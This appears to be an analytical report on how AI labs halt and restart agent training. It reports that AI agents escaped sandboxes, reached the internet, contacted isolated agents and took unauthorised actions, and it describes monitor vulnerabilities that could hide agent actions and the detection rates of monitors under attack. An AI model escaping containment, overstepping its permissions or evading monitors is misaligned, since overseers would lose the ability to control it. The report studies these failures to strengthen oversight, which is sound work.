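In September, OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* reports. An outsider cannot check a company's confidence, but the Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports a more testable condition, that the pause would last until OpenAI had resolved the sandbox flaw. The article also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, who asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply "a Band-Aid".

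OpenAI closed the gap that the agent had used, cut training off from the live internet, and set teams of its own agents to look for other ways out. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. Some of these weaknesses let agents escape their sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI said it repaired the weaknesses before resuming. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

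OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors could detect. An easy, detectable route would still be dangerous if nobody stopped the agent promptly, as happened on 20 September. OpenAI said it had also improved its shutdown systems before the restart. However, it did not announce Control Room until 9 November, and it is unclear how much of that system was working on 1 October.

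The evidence also came three weeks after the restart. The company could have shown the results privately to an outside assessor before restarting, even though there are good reasons not to publish an unrepaired software flaw. METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, before the September incident. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

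#### Models that did not restart

OpenAI did not bring back every model involved in an incident. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it. It also decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September. A company should decide separately whether a research programme may continue and whether a particular model may. A repaired sandbox is good evidence for resuming the programme, but the model keeps what it learned before the halt.

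#### Anthropic's pause

According to Nolan, Anthropic paused training after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model had kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

Anthropic then built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures address the reported behaviour, but Nolan does not describe a test that the measures had to pass before training resumed. Anthropic asked METR to review the incidents, though apparently not to approve the restart. InfoCom reports a six-week delay to initial training, which was a separate decision.

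Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. OpenAI expects to pause again, which is a good reason to agree on a restart procedure before the next incident, while nobody knows whose work will be delayed.

### Safety cases as a condition for restarting

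Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to deployment "in a given context". An incident often shows that the real context differs from the one the safety case assumes. For example, a safety case that assumes the agents have no internet access no longer supports letting them work if they turn out to have it.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" when it proposed its guidelines in September. By November it required an approved case for every job involving agents, but neither Raj nor CIOL identifies who approves these cases or how strong the evidence must be. An approved case at OpenAI may be much less rigorous than one for a nuclear plant. Even so, thezvi thinks the September plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, though he doubts it would be enough.

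Approval alone can be weak evidence that a restart is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. A research lead who is waiting to restart her agents may also assume that restarting is safe and then look for an argument to support it.

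To make a safety case a real condition for restarting, a company should withdraw its approval of the case as soon as an important assumption fails. It should then keep every job that relies on that assumption stopped until someone approves a revised case.

The revised safety case has to address what went wrong. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent, as the original case had assumed it would, but the run continued. The revised case should therefore also include the claim that an alert will stop the run even if nobody responds, along with tests of that claim.

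Some of those tests may mislead, because a model that recognises a replay of a well-known incident may behave better than it would elsewhere. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress. A company should choose its threshold before it sees the results, and should not restart based on tests that the model has probably recognised.

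The person who approves the revised case should be independent of the project and free to refuse. If an outside assessor found the flaw, the company should ask that assessor to confirm the repair before the work resumes. The approval should cover only the model, tools and permissions that the company tested. If researchers later restore the agents' internet access, they need a new approval, even after months of work without another halt.

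## Checking that the authority is real

A company can adopt good rules for halting agents and still fail to stop them in time, as OpenAI did on 20 September 2026. Rehearsals can expose this weakness in advance. Good records can expose another weakness, like the one at Chevron's refinery, where workers had the right to stop unsafe work but hesitated to shut down a whole unit.

### Halt drills

In a halt drill, someone stages an alert without warning the people who have to respond. The internal auditor or the board committee should run it, because it tests both the safety team and the research leads. A drill could work as follows:

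1. The auditor prepares a harmless job that will cross one of the company's limits. For example, she tells an agent in an isolated copy of the cluster to shut down another team's logging program.
2. She informs one senior security officer, who can call off the drill if a real emergency begins.
3. She starts the job at a random time, which may be at night or in the week before a launch.
4. She notes when the monitor raises the alert, when a person begins reviewing it, when someone orders the stop, and when the agent takes its last action.
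5. Before she reveals that the alert was staged, the responders write down what they thought was happening.

In August, such a drill could have revealed to OpenAI that its automatic stop did not work and that staff were relying on it.

Some drills should leave out the monitor. The auditor might ask a randomly chosen researcher to stop another team's job, then see whether she can find the control and whether the system accepts her order. The auditor can also switch off the control service to check that it fails closed, or ask a team to restore last week's code. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". As more halts become automatic, staff will get less practice at ordering them, so drills will matter more.

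At least once a year, a drill should stop training of the next model. At the earlier figure of $500,000 a day, a half-hour stop costs about $10,400, plus the cost of restarting from a checkpoint. If the research lead says even this would be too disruptive, the auditor has learned that nobody is likely to halt the run on weak evidence.

Frequent drills may teach staff to assume that alerts are fake. If half of all alerts are staged, a 5% chance that an alert is real falls to 2.5%. That is still above the 1% threshold in the earlier example, so the right response is the same, but a tired engineer may not realize this. Drills should be much rarer than real alerts, and staff should have to stop the job before asking whether the alert was a drill.

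A few successful drills prove little. Twenty in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Monitors can also respond differently to the same behaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic put 40 specially designed attacks through its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, which puts the average detection rate between 23% and 47%. A single drill using one of those 12 attacks could have made the monitoring look much better or much worse than it was.

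### Records of halts

For every halt, the company should record who ordered it and why, how long it took, what it cost, and whether anyone overrode it. It should also record requests to halt that a manager refused. If any employee may halt an experiment, an employee who asks for permission either does not know she has that right or does not trust it.

Someone who was not involved in the experiment or the halt should later decide whether the halt was a false alarm. An alert alone does not show that the halt was justified. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, explains that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. The reviewer should be allowed to answer "unknown", because investigators sometimes never find out what an agent was doing.

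The times should come from system logs, since people who missed a deadline may recall acting sooner than they did. An auditor can pick ten stopped jobs from the logs and check that each appears in the register. She should also pick ten known incidents and ask why nobody halted the agents sooner.

#### One quarter in figures

Suppose a company runs 6,000 experiments with network access in one quarter. These figures are illustrative.

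| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Halts by automated monitors | 24 |
| Halts by staff acting alone | 2 |
| Staff requests for a manager to halt work | 14, of which managers granted 4 |
| All halts | 30, of which 25 were false |
| Halts that an executive overrode | 3 |
| Time from alert to stop | Median 8 minutes; longest 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Dangerous experiments among the 10 refused requests | 1 |
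| Dangerous experiments in a random sample of 1,000 that nobody had halted or asked to halt | 2 |

The false halts are not the worst result. If each lasted two hours and a halt costs $200,000 a day, they cost about $417,000 in total. The system was worthwhile if the five justified halts together prevented at least that much harm.

The refused requests are more worrying. Staff had the right to halt any of these experiments, yet they asked for permission 14 times and acted alone only twice. One of the ten refused requests concerned a dangerous experiment. A single case is weak evidence, but if anywhere near 10% of refused requests concerned dangerous experiments, managers would be demanding far more proof than a 1% threshold justifies.

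Without the random sample, the company would think it had caught five out of six dangerous experiments. The sample of 1,000 contained two more, which suggests there were about 12 among the 5,960 experiments that nobody questioned. The company therefore probably caught only five out of 18, or 28%. This estimate is rough, because finding two in a sample of this size is compatible with a true total of anywhere from two to about 43 among the 5,960. That puts the share caught between about 10% and 60%, still well below five out of six.

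A board member should ask how long the slowest halt took, since the median doesn't show it, and when each of the three overrides happened. If all three fell in the two weeks before a launch, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the probability of three random dates in a 13-week quarter all falling in those two weeks is (2/13)³, or about 0.4%.

#### What happens to people who halt work

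One quarter is too short to show whether halting work damages careers. Suppose that over two years 40 people halt an experiment and 10 of them (25%) are promoted, compared with 40% of colleagues in similar jobs. If halting made no difference, the chance of 10 or fewer promotions would be about 4%. That gap would justify reviewing the individual cases, but it would not prove retaliation, because people who halt work may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

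The company should also track pay, transfers and departures. A director can learn more by talking privately to a few people whose halts were overridden or turned out to be false alarms. An ordinary employee can ask who last stopped an important job and what that person is doing now.

### Why zero halts may be a bad sign

Since most halts at a 1% threshold will be false, a quarter with no halts needs an explanation. If the 30 halts in the example came from ten similar teams, each team would average three. The chance that a particular team had none would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%, so one quarter without halts from one team is not alarming. The chance of the same team having none for two quarters in a row is only about 0.25%.

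A team may have zero halts for innocent reasons. It may have run fewer agents, or its monitor may have blocked dangerous actions before anyone needed to stop the job. A drill and a random sample of the agents' work can help distinguish these cases from a failure to halt work that should have been stopped. If the team passes the drill and the sample contains nothing dangerous, zero halts is good news.

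Managers should not have a target for the number of halts. They could meet a low target by discouraging people from stopping work, and a high one by stopping harmless jobs.

### How false halts wear the system down

False halts that cause little disruption can still do harm by using up people's attention. Suppose a monitor detects 70% of dangerous experiments and the engineer on duty stops 95% of those it flags, so 66.5% are stopped overall. The company then makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it detects 85% but raises many more false alarms. If the engineer starts dismissing alerts and stops only 60% of the dangerous experiments flagged to her, the share stopped overall falls to 51%, and the company is less safe even though its monitor detects more.

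Hospitals have had this problem with patient monitors. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms needed no clinical action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day may turn down the volume or switch some off.

Researchers can also avoid the monitor by moving work to systems it does not cover, or by dividing a job into pieces too small to trigger it. A company should therefore count the alerts each responder receives and measure how long she spends on each. If one rule causes most of the false halts, the company should fix that rule before raising the threshold for everything.

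### What companies publish

AI companies publish almost none of this. As of early December 2026, OpenAI still seems to have released no figures on its use of Control Room or on false alerts. CIOL found no independent test of the system's performance.

The closest available figure to a count of alerts at OpenAI is from March 2026. According to a summary by LLMBase, the company's monitoring of its internal coding agents had sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers as moderately severe, many of them from deliberate tests. None reached the highest severity level. The monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported. Matching employee reports is a fairly easy test, because employees notice only some problems and a misbehaving agent may try to hide its actions from them. The summary does not give the number of agents stopped.

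Anthropic has published the number of actions its monitor blocked in August, but apparently not how many of those blocks were mistaken. Neither company appears to have published how often someone asked for a pause and did not get one.

Companies could publish quarterly totals for halts, false halts, overrides and drills, along with the slowest response time, without revealing anything about a model. A company that published these alone might look more dangerous than its rivals, which is a good reason for a common reporting rule.

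### What outsiders can require

Most of the new laws and agreements give outsiders information about how a company controls its models, but none of those below clearly gives an outsider the power to halt an agent's internal research.

| Law or agreement | What outsiders get | Power to halt agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Safety reports; the European Commission can demand information and test models | None over research before a model goes on sale; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
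| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | None; fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | None; fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | An audit does not by itself give any |
| White House accord | Independent assessments, by voluntary agreement | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever access the company agrees to | None |

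#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Under the code, companies should assign responsibility for severe risks at every level. A board committee or similar body oversees the risks, executives manage them, a central risk officer supports and monitors that work, and an internal auditor checks it. The code's signs of a healthy safety culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use.

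OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibility mainly to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks "for EU purposes", but the framework does not state that the board can stop research in the United States. OpenAI also assesses the framework itself at least once every 12 months.

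The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could take a dangerous model off the European market while OpenAI's own researchers kept using it elsewhere.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 comes closer to addressing research agents. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance and the risk of catastrophe from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk.

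SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so it could make an internal right to halt partly enforceable. If the framework promised that any engineer could halt a job, and managers routinely prevented engineers from doing so, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and the law does not require them to name anyone who may halt an agent.

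SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a researcher who happens to notice a dangerous agent. A covered employee may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. These provisions protect people who report dangers but, unlike the offshore oil rule, don't expressly protect someone who stops work, such as by halting a colleague's agents.

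New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. An agent can do a great deal in 72 hours, so the state can use the reports to investigate but not to intervene. The bill that legislators first passed would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor. The ban would have applied to deployment, so it might not have covered an experiment inside the company.

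Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor with access to system logs could find where a company's practice differs from its rules, especially if she could order a drill. If she saw only the policies and a list of completed halts, she would miss refused requests to halt work and dangers nobody noticed.

Courts can order a company to stop, but they act slowly. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may change how a company works over months or years, but it won't help an engineer who has to deal with an incident the same night.

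#### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro reports that OpenAI has linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to this accord.

Altman had also pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. The agreements are much narrower. thezvi sets out the terms:

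- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether they have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It may set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
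- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which someone would have to do to find out whether its right to halt works. Apollo's third question, about internal use, comes closest. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which are different from halts.

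Limits on whom assessors can talk to also matter, because logs do not record who wanted to stop a job but kept quiet. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a fair defence of a first trial, but a researcher who fears her manager is unlikely to speak to assessors if the company must be involved first.

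According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor more than they must.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, but it cannot halt work. New laws could change this. InfoCom reports that in late November Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development, hours before OpenAI published its own proposal for shared limits. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce those limits and what part governments would play.

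A company could give outsiders a limited power without waiting for a law. Its contract with an assessor could let her keep an existing halt in force for 48 hours while the board committee hears her evidence. At $200,000 a day, wrongly extending a halt on an experiment with network access would cost the company at most $400,000. The contract should also let her run unannounced drills and talk to any employee in private.
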